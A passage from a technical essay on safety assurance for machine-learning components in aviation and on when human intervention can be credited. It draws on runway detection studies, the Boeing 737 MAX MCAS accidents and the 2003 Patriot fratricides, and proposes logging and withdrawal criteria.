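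The assurance level would also rise. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) assigned assurance levels to three versions of a similar sign detector according to the pilot's role. A version that only shows pilots information needs DAL D, because they remain responsible for watching the surroundings. One that triggers warnings or automatic braking needs DAL C, and one that supports fully autonomous taxiing needs DAL B or A. In its current guidance, EASA does not expect to accept learned components at DAL B or A.

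Researchers working on closely related systems can also disagree about the severity of the same failure. Pai's minor rating for the alert would normally lead to DAL D, whereas Dmitriev and colleagues assign DAL C to a system that provides a warning. With the usual target for each level, moving from DAL D to DAL C would cut the permitted miss rate from 0.124 to 0.061.

To reach DAL C, they added a second network instead of relying more on the pilot. Different people built the two networks, using different designs, programming languages and training images. A monitor compares the results and blocks the output if the networks report different signs or place the sign in clearly different parts of the image. With this arrangement, they argue, each network needs only DAL D. EASA's ban on reducing levels inside a learned component may rule out this reduction, but the comparison still provides a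 check that works when the pilot is distracted.

The monitor can also block a correct detection. The designers set its threshold to keep the output available more than 95% of the time. That availability may be acceptable for a warning that backs up a pilot, but an aircraft taxiing without a pilot would need another way to detect the sign whenever the networks disagreed.

### Why the permitted miss rate looks too easy

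The component fails only after seven misses, so halving a small miss rate cuts the calculated failure probability by a factor of about 2⁷, or 128. This calculation is valid only if misses are independent from one image to the next. But the 12 images show the same sign in the same light within about 1.2 seconds, so if glare hides the sign in one image, it will probably hide it in the next.

Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021) provide some measurements of this effect in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, a study by the Swiss company Daedalean and the FAA. They tested a camera system that shows a small aircraft's position relative to the runway. They noted that errors might persist if difficult conditions caused them, or vanish in the next image if a small detail did. On the approaches used for training, errors stayed correlated for about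 2.7 to 3.5 seconds. If the sign detector behaved similarly, all 12 of its images would fall within one correlated period.

Correlation between misses can greatly change how often the component overlooks a sign, even if the average miss rate stays the same. If a network misses the sign in 10% of images and the misses are independent, the component overlooks one sign in 20,000. If the network instead misses every image of one sign in ten and detects all the others, the component overlooks one sign in ten, which is 500 times its budget.

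A much smaller problem can also break the budget. Suppose one sign in 1,000 is badly lit, and the network misses it in half of the images. Even if those misses are independent, the component would fail to confirm 39% of the badly lit signs, or about one sign in 2,600 overall. That rate is almost twice the minor budget and about 19,000 times the hazardous one. Yet if the network never missed any other sign, its average miss rate would be only 0.05%, far below the permitted 3.1%.

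Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent. He says he assumes independence only to set the requirements, and that developers must verify them with realistic, correlated images. This is reasonable if the developer tests whether the component detects whole signs. But the 0.1 limit on misses per image does not by itself ensure that the safety target is met, because a network could stay within the limit and still miss far too many signs.

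A direct test would treat each approach to a sign, rather than each image, as one trial. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 2 × 10⁻⁴ would take about 15,000 independent approaches, with the component confirming the sign every time. At two signs per flight, that is 7,500 flights, though the developer could also record dedicated taxi runs. The hazardous budget would require 150 million approaches, which no realistic test programme could complete. The developer would have to support the claim in another way, such as by adding a second sensor that does not fail in the same conditions.

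Correlation also reduces the value of a large test set. Balduzzi and colleagues estimate that a million runway images would take 46 flight hours to collect at six images per second, and that 20 professionals would need about six weeks to label them. If images must be three seconds apart to count as independent, those 46 hours contain about 55,000 independent images. That would be enough for Pai's original requirement, but the hazardous case needs 930,000.

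### The landing study of 2021

The Daedalean study also compared a pilot assistance version of the system with an autonomous one. In the first, the system displays guidance and the pilot flies the aircraft. In the second, the guidance goes to an autopilot and no human is involved. Balduzzi and colleagues included the autonomous version only as an example, but they assigned severity classes to its failures.

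| Failure | Pilot flies | Autopilot flies |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong guidance, no warning | Major | Catastrophic |
| Loss of guidance, no warning | Minor | Hazardous |
| Loss of the monitoring function | Major | Catastrophic |
| Wrong guidance, with a warning | Minor | Minor |
| Loss of runway detection, no warning | Minor | Minor |

Removing the pilot raised the assurance level for guidance and monitoring from DAL C to DAL A. Runway detection stayed at DAL D because another landing method was available in both versions. On the scale for large aircraft, the change in hazard class for wrong guidance without a warning would make the target 10,000 times stricter.

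The study relied on the pilot to correct the approach because the pilot can see the runway. The system's operating limits help ensure this by requiring daylight and at least 4 kilometres of visibility. A manufacturer that wanted to use the system in fog would have to reconsider the severity classes, even if the network worked equally well there.

Wrong guidance that comes with a warning is a minor failure with or without a pilot. Without a pilot, a higher-level system receives the warning and switches to another landing method or abandons the approach. An independent monitor can therefore do some of the pilot's work, provided it detects the error and the aircraft has a safe alternative.

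On the second test flight, incorrect data in the runway database made the guidance slightly inaccurate, an error that a pilot might not notice on the display. The display draws the detected edges of the runway on the camera image. If those lines match the runway, the calculated position should be correct, but only if the database has the correct runway dimensions. A pilot who checked only the lines could accept wrong guidance, so looking out of the window or at another instrument would be a better check.

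This failure also came from outside the neural network. Even a perfect network would have produced inaccurate guidance with the wrong runway data, so the network's error rate is only part of the rate of wrong guidance.

### The runway alignment report of 2026

In July 2026, the FAA published a study by GE researchers of a system that steers an aircraft towards the centre of the runway after touchdown. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) considered two versions. In one, at EASA level 2, a human supervises the autopilot and can override it. The other, at level 3B, involves no human.

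The override changed neither the severity nor the assurance level. The report's single hazard assessment covers both versions. It classifies loss of steering, incorrect steering, loss of position data and misleading position data as catastrophic and assigns DAL A to all four. The assessment method allows for crew actions that reduce a failure's effects, but none of these entries has a separate rating for the version with a human.

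The aircraft has three cameras, each connected to a unit with a neural network that estimates the aircraft's position and heading. A flight management computer compares the three results and must announce a failure if they all disagree for ten consecutive cycles. Paul and colleagues considered three units necessary because a single unit cannot detect its own errors, which could be catastrophic.

This is weak evidence about what a regulator would decide. The system is hypothetical, the report does not represent FAA policy, and the researchers assumed DAL A to test their safety arguments on a demanding case. They rejected the credit without measuring how often a human would catch an error. But they did not assume that an override works merely because the aircraft has one.

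The two FAA studies are also less contradictory than they seem, because the human has a different role in each. In the 2021 study, the pilot flies the aircraft, so wrong advice on a display does not move it unless the pilot follows that advice. In the 2026 study, the autopilot steers, so a wrong command moves the aircraft unless the human notices the mistake and takes over.

A pilot who overrides the alignment system might still prevent some accidents. Suppose an aircraft rolls at 35 metres per second with its nose three degrees off line and its wheels ten metres from the runway edge. It would reach the edge in about 5.5 seconds, so an attentive pilot might have time to correct the error. If the nose were ten degrees off, the pilot would have only 1.6 seconds. Even for the smaller error, reclassifying the failure from catastrophic to hazardous would require evidence that pilots fail to correct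 the error no more than one time in 100.

The network the researchers used was less accurate at night, when its average squared error was 15.7, compared with 2.7 to 3.7 in the other lighting conditions. Pilots may also find it harder to judge the aircraft's position at night, so the override could be least reliable when the network's errors are largest.

Three units do not necessarily solve this problem. If all three used the same network, they could make the same mistake in darkness. The computer would then receive three matching outputs and give no warning. In the version with a human, the pilot would have to notice the drift by looking outside. Using different networks, as the two-network sign detector does, would reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

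The network's developers tested it on 26,396 images, almost exactly the number that Pai's method requires for a minor failure. But the images came from one simulated runway, at one image per second, so they were not independent. The method would also require a much larger test set for a catastrophic failure.

Paul and colleagues leave open how to calculate the failure probability of a neural network. Without that number, an assessor could not show that the system meets the catastrophic target, even with good evidence that pilots correct nine errors in ten, because the override would then reduce an unknown accident rate tenfold.

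## How credited human intervention has failed, and how to keep the claim valid

The credit given to human intervention depends on a prediction about what people will do. On the Boeing 737 MAX airliner and in Patriot missile batteries, people did not stop an automatic system's mistakes as its designers or commanders had expected. Official inquiries into both cases recorded enough detail to show which parts of the prediction were wrong, and therefore what an operator should monitor once a system is in service.

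### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software on the Boeing 737 MAX that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). MCAS operated only when pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and it relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time.

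*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigator, explains how pilots could intervene when MCAS moved the stabiliser. They could stop or reverse the movement at any time with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later if the measured angle of attack stayed high. They could also disconnect the stabiliser's motor with the cutout switches. MCAS did not announce its actions, so pilots could override a movement but not veto it beforehand.

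Under FAA guidance, pilots need one second to recognise a failure such as unintended MCAS activation and three more to react, according to BNN Bloomberg's *How a Dumbed Down Calculation Helped Boeing Certify 737 Max Jet*. Boeing assumed pilots would notice the moving trim wheel, the change in flight path or the force on the control column, and would immediately re-trim the aircraft to remove that force. If the movement continued, they would follow a memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Boeing therefore classed unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major.

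An erroneous MCAS activation can be catastrophic if the crew doesn't stop it. Rating it as major raised the maximum allowed rate from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, which was justified only if crews failed to stop it at most once in 10,000 activations.

Boeing had evidence against such a claim. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and found the condition catastrophic. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, Boeing's internal documents gave about four seconds as the typical reaction time and repeatedly mentioned the slow response, but the company never told the FAA. One slow pilot does not establish a failure rate, but supporting a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

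A late design change made slow responses more dangerous. In March 2016, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The stabiliser moved at 0.27 degrees per second, but the assessment of pilot reactions had assumed 0.20. At the faster speed, a pilot who reacted after four seconds faced about 1.1 degrees of movement, and one who took ten seconds faced all 2.5. Boeing had pilots re-evaluate the hazard in a simulator and kept its "major" rating, but it never tested the full 2.5-degree movement in those sessions.

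On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with its left sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and his airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots corrected this, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. It activated more than 20 times in the last six minutes, and the pilots did not fully counter the last few activations. All 189 people on board died.

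Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Its left sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right. The crew used the cutout switches after MCAS's second activation, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down and they had to keep pulling on the column. The recorded data suggest that they later reconnected the motor, and MCAS then acted again. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* adds that the engines stayed at takeoff thrust and that opposing MCAS became increasingly difficult and eventually impossible while the crew were still trying to override it.

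The times in the first two rows below come from ThePrint, and the other details from the NTSB.

| What Boeing assumed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pilots recognise the failure in one second and react within three more | The crew of the accident aircraft's previous flight took 3 minutes 40 seconds to stop MCAS |
| Pilots re-trim immediately | The Lion Air accident crew took up to eight seconds to use the trim switches |
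| Pilots recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the procedure | Neither accident crew did so at the first activation |
| Tests can leave out the cause of the failure | The faulty sensor also set off several other alerts |

On the previous flight, according to the House committee, a third pilot travelling in the cockpit's spare seat recognised the problem and gave instructions that led the crew to use the cutout switches. This was the only one of the three crews to recover, and a safety assessment could not count on a third pilot being there.

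If crews failed one time in 10,000, the chance of at least two failures among three crews would be about 3 in 100 million. Even if they failed one time in ten, the chance would be just under 3%. Investigators looked into these flights after a crash, so they are not a random sample. But two failures at a rate of one in 10,000 would imply about 20,000 activations, and crews would have had to handle nearly all of them without anyone noticing.

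The assessment did not show that pilots would recognise the error among the other alerts likely at that moment. Boeing's simulator tests moved the stabiliser but left out the shaking column and disagreeing instruments that a faulty sensor would also produce. In the accident rate calculation, the tests in effect estimated u, the probability that pilots with sound information fail, but omitted b, the share of wrong actions whose cause also misleads the pilots. For wrong actions caused by a faulty angle-of-attack sensor, b may have been close to one.

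BNN Bloomberg reports that a joint review by several aviation authorities found no studies to support the FAA's figures for pilot recognition and reaction time. According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* (2020), an unfinished FAA review found that Boeing had met every certification requirement, but the draft also implied that the assumptions about reaction time were faulty. A manufacturer could therefore follow the rules and still greatly overstate what its pilots could do.

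In September 2019, the NTSB recommended that the FAA require Boeing and other makers of large airliners to reassess any failure for which they had relied on an immediate pilot response. The new assessments would have to consider every alert that might accompany the failure. The NTSB also asked for validated methods of testing assumptions about pilots, rules requiring those methods, and displays that show pilots which action is most urgent.

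The aircraft was changed before the general guidance was. Air101 (2019) reported that the FAA's deputy head told Congress the revised MCAS would not operate if the two sensors differed by 5.5 degrees or more, and would activate only once unless the problem had been completely resolved. Boeing also had to produce a new integrated safety assessment and fault trees, which an expert board accepted, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). The general guidance followed in 2024 but still sets no success rate for pilots, so the NTSB's request for validated methods appears to be only partly met.

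### Patriot batteries in 2003

Patriot, an American ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft, has an automatic mode in which it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage. Patriot batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, one British and one American, killing three people. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, investigated the successes and the failures.

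The British aircraft was a Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, and the battery fired in self-defence. According to the Ministry of Defence summary copied in the forum thread *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)*, the crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. Their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and did not focus on identifying false alarms.

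This account describes a crew choosing to fire, which is closer to a consent level than to a veto. Requiring approval adds little protection if operators have learned to approve whatever the system recommends.

A minute is much longer than the seconds available in most cockpit examples, so the engagement might have passed a simple time test, but it failed the test of independent information. The Tornado should have identified itself by radio through its identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that this equipment had probably lost power while appearing to the crew to work normally. The battery was also operating autonomously, without the help a wider network might have given. The operators therefore had little information beyond the classification they were supposed to check, so their approval deserved a credit close to one, meaning almost no risk reduction.

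The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. More time could therefore have given the crew better information, but the doctrine of engaging early reduced the time available.

The mix of targets also did not match the training. The Defense Science Board thought the automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq the nine missiles appeared among some 41,000 coalition flights, more than 4,000 for each missile. With so many friendly flights, a low error rate per flight was no reason to trust each classification. If the software mistook only one friendly flight in 4,500 for a missile, operators would see about as many false missiles as real ones. Patriot actually shot down two friendly aircraft, about one for every 20,000 flights, but they were two of the 11 targets in these figures.

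The Board recommended fixing the identification equipment, sharing more information between air defence systems, and giving operators more oversight and control. The last would require changes to software, displays and training.

### Were the displays, training or sensors to blame?

Defenders of human oversight can argue, with good evidence, that relying on people was reasonable in both cases and that other parts of the system failed. The Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Panavia Tornado GR Mk 4A ZG710, Sunday 23 March 2003* lists eight contributory factors, including classification criteria, training, identification procedures and the routing of aircraft. In the Lion Air case, someone had fitted a wrongly calibrated sensor. The Indonesian findings reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives also mention weaknesses in manual flying and communication that had already appeared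 in the pilots' training.

The Board's call for more operator control also supports this argument, because more automation would have been the obvious remedy if people had been the main problem.

Credit for human intervention covers the whole chain from sensor to control, so none can be claimed for a fault the operator cannot recognise, whatever the reason. An override that fails because a sensor was wrongly calibrated still counts as a failure, because the override was partly meant to catch the results of sensor faults.

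The second MAX crash also shows that regulators' attempt to fix the problem with better instructions did not make the override reliable enough. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the effects of a faulty sensor and told pilots to set the switches to cutout and leave them there. The Ethiopian crew did use the switches, but by then the aircraft was badly out of trim, and they apparently reconnected the motor later. This was a single flight, so it cannot show that better instructions never help.

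The permanent fix compared readings from two sensors and prevented repeated activations, so pilots had less to do. Boeing had used a similar approach on an earlier military tanker. According to the House committee, MCAS on that aircraft used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and pilots could deactivate it by pulling back on the stick.

Better displays, training and sensors can justify a new credit once a trial has shown that they work, but not the earlier one, because people had to act with the equipment and training they had at the time.

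### What to log

On the day before the Lion Air aircraft crashed, its crew used the cutout switches to override the automation, which took them more than three minutes. The assessment had assumed four seconds, and that difference should have been enough to question the credit. After landing, the captain reported the airspeed and altitude alerts but did not mention the switches, so the next crew did not know that anyone had needed them.

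Pilots may not recognise the significance of what they have just done, so their reports are not enough. An independent reviewer should sort the aircraft's automatic records into the types below.

| Event to log | How to identify it | What it updates |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong action | The automation announces or starts an action that was not needed | W, the rate of wrong actions |
| Veto in time | The pilot cancels a wrong action within the veto window | u, as a success |
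| Late veto | The pilot cancels after the window has closed | u, as a failure, even if nobody is hurt |
| No veto | The wrong action continues | u, as a failure |
| False veto | The pilot cancels a needed action and does not correct the mistake in time | x |
| Missed action | The automation does nothing when it should act | m, and r if the pilot does not step in |
| Veto unavailable | The button, announcement or pilot is out of action | u, in proportion to the time lost |

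Each entry should also record how many seconds remained, what other alerts were active and which information led the pilot to cancel. A veto that succeeded with half a second to spare may be an early sign that the next one will fail. If the pilot can't name an independent source of information, the success may have been luck.

### What result withdraws the credit

Some single events should immediately suspend the credit for a particular cause, because they show that the assumption behind the credit is false and waiting for more failures would not make the evidence much clearer. They include a fault that both triggers the wrong action and hides or disguises it, a cancel control that does not work, a cancellation window shorter than assumed in the safety case, and a system that repeats the action after the pilot cancels it.

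Other failures may be bad luck, since a pilot with a failure probability of 0.1 will sometimes fail. The limits below use the earlier automatic descent example, with a fleet that flies three million hours a year. Each limit is a result that would occur less than 5% of the time if the safety case's assumption were true.

| Assumption in the safety case | Result that contradicts it |
|---|---|
| Pilots fail to stop one wrong descent in ten | 2 failures in the first 3 wrong descents, 3 in the first 8, or 4 in the first 14 |
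| Pilots cancel one needed descent in 500 | 1 false veto in the first 25 needed descents, or 2 in the first 177 |
| The automation announces 70 wrong descents in 100 million hours | 6 or more in one year |

Checking several limits over several years increases the chance of withdrawing a sound credit. An operator may have to accept that, because keeping an unsound one could lead to deaths. The third result means the automation is producing more errors than the pilots' veto can compensate for. It does not show that the pilots are worse than expected.

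This fleet would see only about two wrong descents a year, so real events cannot quickly reveal a decline in pilots' ability to intervene. Simulator checks can provide more data. Suppose 100 pilots a year each face one unexpected wrong descent during routine training. If their failure probability were still 0.1, there would be only about a 4% chance of 16 or more failures, so a result that high would suggest that performance had declined. Pilots are more alert in a simulator, so a good result there cannot cancel out bad results in service.

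### Changes that require a new assessment

A software update needs a new assessment if it changes what the automation does, how fast or how often it acts, or what pilots see. The MCAS redesign changed the size of the stabilizer movement, which changed the consequences of a slow response. Even an update that only removes errors can reduce the credit, because pilots may become less likely to catch the errors that remain. A new operating environment can also reduce the credit, as it did for the Patriot crews.

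Reducing the crew from two pilots to one also invalidates trial results from two-pilot crews. The remaining pilot has more work, and nobody can step in if that pilot is ill or has left the controls.

Asking one remote pilot to supervise several aircraft changes even more. Suppose each aircraft needs the pilot's full attention 5% of the time, independently of the others, and a pilot busy with one aircraft always misses a wrong action on another. A free pilot fails one time in ten.

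| Aircraft per pilot | Chance that another aircraft has the pilot's attention | Overall veto failure probability | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.10 | 10 |
| 2 | 5% | 0.15 | 6.9 |
| 5 | 19% | 0.27 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 37% | 0.43 | 2.3 |

The result is worse if the aircraft fail together. If the same software error affected all ten, the pilot would face ten countdowns at once. In the earlier example, cancelling one wrong turn took seven seconds of a ten-second window, so the pilot could stop only one of the ten turns.

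US flight rules assume a pilot can look out of the cockpit window, which a remote pilot cannot do. According to the National Academies, some applicants felt they had to avoid control stations that handle flight-critical functions for one or more remote aircraft, because there was no accepted way to show compliance. A manufacturer cannot show compliance by reusing a credit for human intervention that was measured in a conventional cockpit.

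Declining skill is harder to notice because nobody announces it as a change. Gan and Gan propose regular tests of people working without the automated aid, using new cases with known answers. Where natural errors are too rare, the tests can include deliberate ones. They combine the results into d′, the distance between the two curves in the signal detection model:

d′ = z(share of errors detected) − z(share of sound work wrongly rejected)

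Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose that pilots in a test stop 90% of wrong actions and cancel 5% of right ones, which gives a d′ of 2.9. A year later they still stop 90% of wrong actions but cancel 20% of right ones, so d′ falls to 2.1. A record of wrong actions alone would not show that the pilots have become worse at telling right actions from wrong ones. In Gan and Gan's example, testing 100 cases of each kind measures d′ with a standard error of about 0.25, so smaller tests could easily miss a change of this size.

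Gan and Gan suggest three requirements modelled on US rules for nuclear reactor operators: a minimum amount of unaided practice, a regular test, and a supervised return for anyone who falls short. Reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter, or complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Airline pilots need three takeoffs and landings in 90 days, but that rule does not ensure that they practise recognising a wrong automatic action.

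Someone also has to check that the practice takes place. In 2013, the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often. Three years later, a government auditor found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often they did.

Training takes time to work, so a promise to retrain cannot justify a credit in the meantime. Gan and Gan give an example in which staff lose 10% of their capability each period and new training takes four periods to have an effect. To stay above the required level until then, they must start about 37% above it. Staff who start exactly at the required level fall below it in the next period.

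### What must replace the credit

Withdrawing a credit means setting the veto failure probability to one in the calculation. In the descent example, all 70 wrong descents per 100 million hours would then go ahead. Adding the three accidents from missed and cancelled descents would bring the total to 73, against a target of ten. The operator cannot keep flying on the basis of the old estimate while it looks for a better one.

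The quickest remedy is usually to restrict the conditions in which the system operates. An airline could switch off automatic descent over high ground, where a wrong descent is most dangerous, though crews there would lose its protection against a real loss of pressure. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for friendly aircraft, which would reduce how often a battery could mistake one for a missile. If no restriction makes the system safe enough, the operator has to suspend it, which for the MAX meant grounding the whole fleet.

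An independent technical safeguard can allow wider use again. Suppose a monitor with its own pressure sensor blocks nine wrong descents in ten, but also one needed descent in 1,000. If the pilots keep their cancel button and still make two false vetoes, the automation may announce up to 60 wrong descents per 100 million hours. Removing the button would raise this limit to 80 by eliminating the false vetoes. The monitor needs its own evidence of reliability and must not share the fault it is supposed to detect.

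The third option is to improve the automation until it meets the target without help. With the cancel button still in place, the limit would be seven wrong descents in 100 million hours, a tenth of the original figure. Confirming this through service experience would take 14 years, because the fleet would have to fly about 43 million hours without a wrong descent. The manufacturer would therefore need evidence from analysis and testing.

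A warning to pilots or extra training can accompany any of these measures, but neither should restore the credit until a new trial of the revised system, with all the alerts a real fault would produce, supports a new failure probability. The safety case should also name in advance who can restrict or suspend the system. Between the two MAX crashes, airlines flew the aircraft for more than four months with the original MCAS software and a revised pilot procedure.
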